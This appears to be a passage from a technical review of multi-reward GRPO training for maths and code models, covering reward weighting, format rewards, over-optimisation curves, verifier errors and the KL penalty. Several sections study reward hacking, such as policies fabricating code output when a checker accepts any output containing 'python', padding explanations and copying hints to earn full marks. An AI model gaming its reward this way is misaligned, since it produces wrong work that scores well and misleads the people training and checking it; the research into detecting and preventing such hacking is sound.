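The adaptive weights in the table come from the repair that Yuan and colleagues propose, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP). At each step, AMRP computes a priority for every reward from its running average $\mu_i$, its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and its latest change $\Delta_i$:

$$U_i=\mathrm{softplus}\big(5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big)\cdot\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i+\epsilon}\Big)\cdot\mathrm{softplus}(-5\Delta_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{3\,U_i}{\sum_j U_j}$$

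Here $\bar\mu$ is the average of the three $\mu_i$, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and softplus is a smooth, increasing function that is close to zero for very negative inputs. A reward gets more weight if it lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving.

With the figures from step 35, AMRP gives accuracy a weight of about 2.1 and format and length about 0.46 each, assuming that format and length each average 0.59, that all three rewards are all-or-nothing, and that they are improving at the same rate. A wrong answer with tags and an acceptable length then scores 0.9 instead of 2, and a correct answer with neither scores 2.1 instead of 1.

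Fixed weights that favoured accuracy (1.5, against 0.75 for each of the other two rewards) did worse, with an average accuracy of 45.9%. This is not surprising, because a tagged wrong answer and an untagged correct one still tie at 1.5.

It is hard to know how much of AMRP's success comes from adapting the weights, because AMRP moves a long way towards rewarding only accuracy, and Yuan and colleagues report no run that did only that. AMRP also can't fix groups in which every answer is wrong, because GRPO cancels a common weight on format and length, however small AMRP makes it.

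The gains over the untrained policy are also modest. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 86.4% to 86.6%. On AIME it rose by 5.9 points, but that test has only 30 different problems, so the gain is about two problems. These are single runs, and the weakest AMRP setting tested averaged 54.5%, slightly below the untrained policy.

The paper's PPO results complicate the claim that adding the rewards causes the failure. With the same three rewards and equal weights, PPO ended at 54.3% accuracy, 1.6 points below the untrained policy, whereas GRPO lost 18.4 points. GRPO's normalisation may therefore be part of the cause. However, PPO's format score also rose much less, so PPO may just have learned less in the same number of steps.

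In *GRPO-λ*, Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) tested a variant of GRPO that weights tokens differently. When they rewarded both format and accuracy without first fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on the format, training could become unstable, and after many steps the policy settled on whichever reward was easier. They give no figures for this.

They solved this by first teaching the format through fine-tuning on examples, then rewarding only accuracy. The policy kept using the format throughout reinforcement learning, so the format reward was unnecessary. This may not always work, because models trained on one of their four datasets often failed to give answers in a valid format at test time.

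### Normalising each reward separately

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, instead blame the way GRPO adds up several rewards before normalising, which lets the reward that varies most dominate the advantage. For large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98.

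MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results:

$$A^{\text{MO}}=\sum_i\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}$$

Both correlations are then 0.71, and rescaling a reward no longer changes anything.

Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, the model raised its readability score by producing text that wasn't Chinese in 68.7% of cases, up from 14.7% before training. MO-GRPO lowered the figure to 5.6%, and ordinary GRPO with a penalty for answering in the wrong language lowered it to 1.2%. On this measure, fixing the faulty reward worked at least as well as using MO-GRPO.

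MO-GRPO's insensitivity to scale is a drawback for format rewards because it cancels the developer's weighting of the rewards in every group, not only in those without a correct answer. In the mixed group from the earlier table, the advantages become +2, 0, 0 and −2, so a right answer without tags gets the same advantage as a wrong answer with them.

The distortion is more obvious when an output is rare. Suppose that in a group of eight, the only correct answer is also the only one without tags. It gets +2.65 for correctness and −2.65 for format, so its total advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. Ordinary GRPO with a format weight of 0.2 would give it an advantage of +2.65.

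Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is a problem when the goals aren't equally important, and suggest multiplying each normalised reward by a weight. With a format weight of 0.2, the group of four wrong answers would get advantages of ±0.2 instead of ±1, so the weighting should keep format's influence small on hard problems. They left testing it to later work.

Normalising each reward separately has had mixed results in mathematics. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, GDPO, which does this, reached 52.5% accuracy with equal weights, compared with 37.5% for GRPO. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, MO-GRPO, which also does this, collapsed when responses were rewarded for using fewer than 200 tokens. Qwen3-4B solved 21.7% of problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 63.4% when only correct answers earned a reward. Yuan and colleagues' length reward allowed 2,800 tokens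 of reasoning, so it conflicted much less with accuracy.

### Adding format or requiring it

A wrong answer can earn a format reward only if the training reward allows it. Developers can prevent this by giving credit only when the answer is both right and well formatted, or by paying a format bonus only for right answers:

| Answer | Added with weight 0.2 | Format required | Bonus only if right |
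|---|---|---|---|
| Right, formatted | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, unformatted | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, formatted | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, unformatted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under either gate, a group of four wrong answers scores all zeros, so every advantage is zero. The gates differ in how they treat a correct answer that doesn't follow the format. Requiring the format is risky early in training if the policy seldom uses it. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct followed the layout used by Yuan and colleagues in only 9% of its AIME outputs, so most of its correct answers there could have received no reward under this requirement.

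*Multi-Reward Hacking* tested both designs with the brevity and negative-answer rewards. For Qwen3-4B, the figures are the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts:

| Reward | With brevity | With negative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 4.1% |
| Both required | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| Bonus only if correct | 58.1% | 63.2% |

Requiring both failed almost as badly as adding them. With the negative-answer reward, this was because a correct solution could earn credit on only about 5% of the problems. With the brevity reward, a lucky guess earned full credit while a correct solution of 300 tokens earned none. The conditional bonus still gave long correct solutions half credit. It reduced accuracy somewhat but shortened the average output from 310 to 175 tokens.

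A required format should be less dangerous than either of these, because almost any correct solution can include tags. A simple model from the same paper shows why. Suppose a careful strategy is right 91% of the time but earns the second reward only 10% of the time, while a lazy strategy is right 10% of the time and always earns the second reward. With equal weights, the careful strategy averages 1.01 and the lazy one 1.10, so training favours the lazy one. If careful solutions could earn the second reward 99% of the time, they would average 1.90, and training would favour them instead. Rewarding tags therefore favours lazy solutions mainly when something else, such as a tight token limit, keeps careful solutions from including them.

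Gates work less well with a learned reward model, because it rarely gives a wrong answer exactly zero. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes multiplying the main reward by a secondary reward, so that the secondary reward matters little when the main one is low. GRPO's normalisation can undo this. If four wrong answers each score 0.02 and the gate multiplies the scores of the two that lack the required format by zero, the rewards are 0.02, 0.02, 0 and 0, which GRPO normalises to +1, +1, −1 and −1. The method did well in the paper's experiments on length, where its scaling factor never drops to zero. For a format gate, it would be safer to set every score below some threshold to exactly zero before multiplying.

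### Can a format reward raise accuracy by itself?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for including a boxed answer, whether or not the answer was right. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers and 21.4 points with random rewards.

One explanation is that the untrained model was already more capable than its score suggested. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of improved reasoning should at least require the trained model to beat the untrained one given a few worked examples in its prompt. An earlier version of the paper reported a 16.4-point gain from the format reward, and Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of that work, lists an adjusted gain of about zero beside that figure. The original researchers also report, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*,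 that a meaningless prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

Another explanation, from *Spurious Rewards*, is that clipping in GRPO amplifies behaviours the model learned in earlier training, even when the reward carries no information. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that, under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the policy's outputs are. Both accounts are most useful for random rewards, because a format reward carries information and can change the policy's behaviour without clipping.

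Other researchers suspect that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to contaminated data, but none of the misleading rewards it tests (random, inverted or based on wrong labels) is a reward for format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorised answers inside the network, and treats a question as leaked if the model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumption is doubtful for a format reward, because an answer may also be marked right after training only because the checker can now read it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that its training data do not appear among Qwen's listed sources, but this doesn't rule out a leak of the test problems.

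These explanations are compatible, and all of them could depend on the model. *Spurious Rewards* reports that the gains do not generalise to other model families. On Olmo2-7B, only rewards for correct answers gave a clear improvement.

A simple check on the format reward would be to regrade the untrained model's outputs, using a person or a strong judge to find the answers wherever they appear. If accuracy rose by about 14 points, the reward had mostly taught the model to put its answers where the checker searches for them. If accuracy barely changed, the reward had changed how the model solves problems, and memory or better use of existing skills would be a more likely explanation.

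## How does over-optimisation unfold, and which scoring errors cause it?

As a policy moves away from its starting point, the true reward typically rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Random scoring errors mostly slow learning. The fall in true reward comes mainly from errors that consistently favour certain wrong outputs, because the policy can learn to write those outputs.

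### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this curve in 2022, using general instructions instead of mathematics problems. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then used PPO to train policies against those reward models. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

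They measure how far the policy has moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gain in gold score well:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The number $a$ sets how fast the gain grows at first, and $b$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. (These are α and β in the paper, renamed here because β usually stands for the weight of the KL penalty.) The formula probably doesn't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

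With the illustrative, unmeasured values $a=1$ and $b=0.3$, the slope of the curve, $a-b-b\log d$, reaches zero when $\log d=a/b-1=2.33$. The gain therefore peaks at $d=10.3$, a KL of about 106. It returns to zero when $\log d=a/b=3.33$, or $d=28$, a KL of about 786.

| $d$ | KL | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 (peak) |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |
| 35 | 1,225 | −2.3 |

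The curve is quite flat near the peak. Stopping at half the peak's KL would lose only about 5% of the gain, so a developer doesn't need to stop exactly at the peak. But the peak's position is very sensitive to $b$. Lowering $b$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from a KL of 106 to 403 and raises the gain there from 3.1 to 5.0.

In the experiments, a single value of $a$ worked for reward models of every size, so a larger reward model helped by lowering $b$. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

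These KL values don't carry over from one method to another. Picking the best of 60,000 responses corresponds to a KL of only about 10, while PPO needed far more KL for both the rise and the fall. Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not raise the curve.

### How much data the reward model has seen

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also varied the amount of training data for the reward model, but found no clean formula for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. It analyses a simplified setting in which the true reward of every response is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and proves that the gain over the starting policy is at most

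$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data, $\sigma$ is the spread of the true rewards, and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. While $K$ is small, the limit grows with $\sqrt K$, much like the early part of the 2022 curve. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise the limit, because the data contain too little information about which responses are best.

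To test this, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then used each trained model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest gold score reached as the number of responses increased. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt M$. A curve in $\log M$ did almost as well (99.0%), so it is more certain that the peak grows slowly than that it follows a particular curve. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

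The bound levels off but doesn't fall. The proof includes a reward model that no policy can over-optimise. It scores each response by its expected true reward given the data, so any policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward. A lack of data therefore limits the gain in true reward, but true reward falls only if the reward model rates some outputs higher than its data justify.

The paper advises letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. This advice is hard to turn into a number for reinforcement learning. Picking the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL of about 8, and the researchers only selected from or reweighted the responses of a fixed policy. They leave policy training to future work.

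Neither paper used group-based training, and mathematics was at most one topic among many in their prompts. None of the studies of GRPO on mathematics discussed so far has fitted such a curve, so there are no measured values of $a$ and $b$ for predicting when a mathematical run will peak. The curve may also be too smooth, since training against one fine-tuned answer judge looked normal for about 450 iterations and then collapsed.

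### Why independent noise can't explain the fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton considered the simplest possible kind of scoring error, in which the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, each additional point of proxy reward brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true reward. If the two variances are equal, this is half a point. The policy improves less than its scores suggest, but more proxy reward still means more true reward. Since their measured gold scores did fall, they concluded that the noise must have a different distribution or that some other kind of error must be involved.

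Research on right-or-wrong rewards has reached a similar conclusion. Gupta and Joshi sorted the results of the 58 studies they surveyed by kind of error and found that the kind matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly delay learning, errors tied to particular problems do gradual or limited damage, and false positives that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. They took the distinction between random and systematic errors from a single controlled study, so their survey organises the evidence but doesn't independently confirm that this is the right way to divide the errors.

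### Random errors and the sign of J

The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong solutions that a scorer accepts, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of correct solutions that it rejects. Statisticians combine them into Youden's index:

$$J=1-\text{false-positive rate}-\text{false-negative rate}$$

A perfect scorer has $J=1$, and one that accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often has $J=0$. If $J$ is negative, the scorer accepts wrong solutions more often than correct ones.

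Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does with such a scorer, assuming that its errors depend only on whether the solution is correct. Let $p$ now be the probability that the policy gets a given problem wrong. The average advantage of a correct solution then exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma(p)$, where $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In an idealised version of training with continuous updates and a learning rate $\eta$, $p$ changes at the rate

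$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether the share of wrong solutions rises or falls. If $J$ is positive, the share falls toward zero, provided that the policy sometimes solves the problem at the start. If $J$ is zero, the share has no systematic trend, and if $J$ is negative, it rises toward one. Even a scorer that accepts 60% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones has a $J$ of 0.3, so in theory the policy still learns to solve the problem.

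Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python programming tasks with random errors added to the scoring. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi describe a supporting result from mathematics, in which Lv and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO and reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. When they reversed the rewards on half the questions, which makes $J$ zero overall, the model did not learn.

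According to Rad and colleagues, noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, which holds only if training can go on indefinitely. In their theory, without false negatives, the remaining share of wrong solutions eventually shrinks with the square of training time, so training ten times as long cuts it by a factor of 100. With random false negatives, the same extra training cuts it by a factor of only 10. Real runs are limited in length, and Gupta and Joshi report that random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points in fixed-length runs with a KL penalty and no clipping. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although $J$ was 0.4.

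Studies disagree about which random errors are worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, the programming policy at $J=0.3$ scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. However, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, cite an experiment on GSM8K in which false negatives did more damage. The formula for $\dot p$ suggests that both could be right. The table gives $J/\sigma(p)$, which sets the speed of learning, for two scorers with a $J$ of 0.3:

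| Scorer | Policy wrong 80% of the time | Policy wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 60% of wrong solutions, rejects 10% of correct ones | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Accepts 10% of wrong solutions, rejects 60% of correct ones | 0.82 | 0.63 |

False positives slow learning more on problems the policy usually gets wrong, and false negatives slow it more on problems the policy usually solves. The programming policy failed most of its tasks, whereas GSM8K is fairly easy for many models, so the difference in difficulty may explain the disagreement.

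### Errors that the policy can trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random errors with *systematic* ones, which depend on the question or on what the policy writes. The experiments used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly, and added one kind of error at a time to the checker. The policies were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Both started at a true reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 with an error-free checker.

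| Error added to the checker | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formula marker | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects every answer in English | Rose after a longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stopped rising too early |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | Stopped rising too early |
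| Accepts any output containing "python" | Collapsed |

False negatives did little lasting harm. When the checker rejected answers in English, almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models could then learn arithmetic, because they could avoid the false negatives without giving wrong answers.

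False positives reward the policy for repeating an error. When the checker accepted approximate answers, it accepted nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost every output then earned the same reward, so the advantages vanished before the policy had learned to calculate exactly.

The two keywords caused such different outcomes because the policies learned different habits along with them. The policy trained on "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly correct working, whereas the one trained on "python" wrote code and made up the code's output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report that the "python" policy ended up solving 0.6% of problems at the first attempt and the "Certainly" policy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for training with an error-free checker.

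To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. They calculate the advantages that an error-free checker would give and average them over the outputs that contain the trigger. Suppose half the outputs in a group are correct, so the true advantages are +1 and −1. If the trigger appears in one correct output and two wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or −0.33. They then repeated the training with various three-token phrases as triggers:

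| | Trigger occurs mostly in correct outputs | Trigger occurs mostly in wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Common before training | Plateau | Collapse |
| Rare before training | Often spreads, then plateau | Usually dies out |

A rare trigger that occurs mostly in wrong outputs probably disappears because the policy learns to solve the problems before it samples the trigger often enough for it to be reinforced. The effect of a scoring error therefore depends partly on what the policy tends to write at the start of training. For example, an error triggered by code could severely damage a model that often writes code but have no effect on one that never does.

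The checker's total error rate was a poor predictor of the policy's accuracy. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted approximate answers and halved its range of accepted errors, so that it tolerated errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. The checker then made strictly fewer errors, but the policy's accuracy ended up lower, especially for OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided range pushes the policy towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

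$J$ doesn't predict the collapse either. A checker that accepts every output containing "python" never rejects a correct answer, so its false-negative rate is zero and its $J$ can't be negative. Under the theory of Rad and colleagues, such a scorer could at worst stop the policy from learning. But the theory assumes that every wrong solution has the same chance of acceptance, so correct solutions score higher on average than any kind of wrong one. Here, wrong solutions that contain the keyword get full marks every time, just as correct ones do.

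These errors are artificial and the task is simple arithmetic, so the experiments show what can happen but not how often. Gupta and Joshi list a similar failure with a real learned reward. When Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model to score whole solutions, the GSM8K accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy dropped from 71.1% to 31.2%.

### How wrong answers replace correct ones

In Mroueh's idealised version of GRPO, training doesn't favour a hack over a correct solution when both earn a reward of 1, because every accepted output becomes more likely by the same factor. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that ordinary gradient updates can change the probabilities of accepted outputs by different factors.

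They divide outputs into correct ones, hacks (wrong but accepted) and rejected ones. Let $A$ be the share of all outputs that the scorer accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. The proxy reward is $A$ and the true reward is $A(1-q)$. Their first proposition states that, at some point in training, the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls if and only if, at some moment,

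$$A\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot A$$

The right-hand side is the correctness the policy gains because the scorer accepts more of its outputs. The left-hand side is the correctness it loses because a larger share of the accepted outputs are hacks. Suppose the scorer accepts 70% of outputs, and 56% of the accepted outputs are hacks. Raising acceptance by one percentage point adds 0.44 points of correctness, while raising the hacked share by one point removes 0.70. Correctness therefore falls if the hacked share grows by more than about 0.63 points for each added point of acceptance.

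The condition describes over-optimisation without explaining why the hacked share should grow. For that, let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which to change the policy's parameters to make correct solutions, hacks and rejected outputs more likely (formally, the gradients of their log-probabilities). The second proposition states that the hacked share grows if and only if

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

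The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct solutions over rejected outputs also favour hacks over correct solutions. For example, learning to present an answer neatly may make both correct solutions and hacks more likely, but increase hacks more. The second term is never negative and, other things being equal, grows with the hacked share, so hacks become easier to reinforce as they become more common.

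The effect is clearest when a problem has only one output of each kind and the policy has a separate parameter for each output. The hacked share then grows when the hack is more likely than the correct solution and shrinks when it is less likely. If the policy writes a correct solution 2% of the time and a wrong solution that the reward model accepts 5% of the time, training would favour the wrong one even though both earn the same reward.

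The proofs assume a fixed scorer that only accepts or rejects and never rejects a correct solution. They also assume a fixed set of problems and updates that follow the exact gradient smoothly. Real training has random sampling, finite steps and an optimiser such as AdamW, and GRPO normalises the rewards. The second proposition holds only at a given moment, so a hacked share that is growing may later shrink.

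In simulations with exact updates, correctness kept rising when hacks made up 10% of accepted outputs at the start, and fell throughout when they made up 50%. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, which reproduces the shape of the 2022 curve with a scorer that never rejects a correct answer.

Moya and colleagues also tried GRPO on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. It had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules, but the scorer checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with a correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full marks. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, averaging the results over five seeds:

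| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted outputs | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct outputs | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacks among accepted outputs | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All three figures moved in the same direction in every seed. At the start, the scorer accepted every correct output and about 56% of wrong ones, so $J$ was 0.44. This is well within the range where random errors would only slow learning.

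This is a toy task, and the researchers had taught the model the hack. Hacks outnumbered correct solutions from the start, in this run and in a second with a different mixture. The experiment therefore shows that GRPO can replace correct solutions with equally rewarded wrong ones, but not how often this would happen with a policy that rarely hacks at first. Copying a hint is also probably easier to learn than applying the rules six times.

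Moya and colleagues prove that no method can reliably detect hacks from the training log alone (the prompts, outputs, rewards and updates), because the log would look exactly the same if every accepted output were correct. The proof doesn't apply to someone who knows the task and checks some of the outputs. When the researchers audited about a quarter of the accepted outputs and used the results to push the policy away from hacks, correctness rose to 95.2% from the same starting point.

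### Errors that don't become a habit

Systematic false positives do not always spread during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose ordinary tests let some wrong programs through. During training, the share of programs that were wrong but accepted drifted down in one model family and stayed flat in the other two. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points without affecting accuracy on held-out tasks. However, the average does not show that close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable group of tasks.

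These errors probably didn't spread because each set of tests misses different bugs. A bug that passes the tests for one task seldom passes those for another, so the policy has no general trick to learn, whereas the word "python" works on every maths problem.

A wrong reference answer in mathematics rewards a wrong answer to only one problem. Gupta and Joshi report a study by Zhu and Kang that replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The drop grew steadily with the number of errors, without a sudden collapse.

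A learned reward model is more likely to make the dangerous kind of error, the kind that repeats across problems. It applies the same parameters to every problem, so if it overrates a confident tone or a long solution on one, it may well do so on thousands of others.

### Can developers predict the damage before training?

Egashira and colleagues think error rates alone can't predict the outcome. Arunkumar and colleagues are more optimistic about a test that compares how a scorer ranks outputs. In their non-mathematical task, a program allows or blocks requests based on ten features, and a policy with 4 billion parameters has to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. Because the program is simple enough to analyse completely, they can calculate the true reward of every explanation.

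Before training, they wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each scorer gave the worse of two a higher score, which they call the *selection error*. They also checked whether the scores were too high or too low on average.

One scorer rewarded an explanation if the features it named were enough to determine the decision, but couldn't detect whether it also named irrelevant ones. It scored the worse explanation higher in 20.8% of comparisons. During training, the policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when only three mattered. The proxy reward reached 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871.

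Selection error, the rate at which a scorer prefers the worse explanation, didn't predict the kind of failure by itself. A scorer with heavy random noise had a selection error of 30.8% but only weakened learning. A scorer that checked only the decision had the highest selection error, at 50.4%. It gave every output full marks almost immediately, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no signal. Telling these cases apart also required knowing the direction of the scoring errors and doing a short trial run to measure how often all rewards were equal.

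The padding scorer did worse than the exact reward in all ten repeat runs, which used other models and settings. The gap exceeded two standard errors in seven of those runs, but its size varied too much to predict.

The audit could find the weakness because some of the test explanations were padded. Developers testing a mathematical reward model this way would have to guess which kinds of wrong solution a policy might discover. Fixed tests of answer judges have already missed exploits that policies later found.

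## What does the KL penalty do in group-based training?

The KL penalty discourages outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. Ideally, this keeps a rare hack rare unless its extra score is large compared with β, the weight of the penalty. GRPO differs from this ideal in several ways, two of which make the protection much weaker than one would expect from the value of β.

### The policy that training aims for

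For a given problem, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy writes output $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ the probability under the reference policy, and $r(y)$ the score. The KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

For each output, the logarithm measures how much more likely the output has become. The sum averages this over the outputs that the policy now writes. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise the expected score minus β times this divergence:

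$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one adds a multiplier λ for that constraint, differentiates with respect to $\pi(y)$ and sets the result to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

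Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that depends only on the score. If one output scores β more than another, its factor is $e$ (about 2.7) times as large.

### A rare hack with a slightly higher score

Suppose the reference policy writes a correct solution with probability 0.30, a wrong one with probability 0.699 and a hack with probability 0.001. The reward model scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 1.0. The formula then gives these optimal policies:

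| β | Correct | Wrong | Hack | Average score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.341 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 95.4% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 0.868 | 1.0 |
| 0.04 | 96.1% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.904 | 1.3 |
| 0.0175 | 50% | 0.0% | 50% | 0.950 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 0.999 | 6.8 |

Lowering β from 0.04 to 0.01 raises the average score by about 0.1 and cuts accuracy from 96% to 1%.

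The switch happens where the hack's extra score equals its extra cost. A policy that always writes the correct solution has a KL of log(1/0.30), or 1.2, and one that always writes the hack has a KL of log(1/0.001), or 6.9. The hack therefore costs 5.7β more and earns 0.1 more, so the two break even at β = 0.1/5.7, or about 0.0175. In general, the break-even value is

$$\beta=\frac{\text{hack's score}-\text{correct solution's score}}{\log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct})/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{hack})\big)}$$

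The KL penalty stops suppressing the hack over a narrow range of β. Reducing β by a little more than half, from 0.0285 to 0.0127, raises the hack's share from 10% to 90%. A developer who doesn't know the hack's score or its starting probability can't tell where this range lies.

The break-even β falls slowly as the hack becomes rarer, because rarity enters the formula through a logarithm. If the hack started at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the break-even β would fall only from 0.0175 to 0.008, but doubling the hack's score advantage doubles it. If the hack and the correct solution score the same, their ratio stays at 1 to 300 at any β, as in Mroueh's analysis of right-or-wrong rewards.

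The penalty also discourages a correct solution that the reference policy writes once in a thousand attempts as much as it discourages an equally rare hack.

When β is small, good and terrible policies score almost the same on the objective. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a policy falls short of the best possible objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. At β = 0.01, the policy in the table that is right 96% of the time falls short by only 0.04. A training run that stops early might therefore stay near that policy, even though the optimal policy almost always hacks the reward.

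### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO doesn't weigh the penalty against the raw score. It first divides the scores by the group's standard deviation σ, so for a single problem it trades off

$$\frac{\text{expected score}}{\sigma}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

If σ were constant, multiplying the objective by σ wouldn't change which policy is best, and the objective would become the expected score minus βσ times KL. So using a KL coefficient of β with scores divided by σ is roughly equivalent to using βσ with the raw scores.

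In the worked example, the reference policy's scores have a standard deviation of 0.37, so a β of 0.04 acts like a β of 0.015. This is below the break-even value of 0.0175, so the hack's share at the optimum rises from 4% to 75%.

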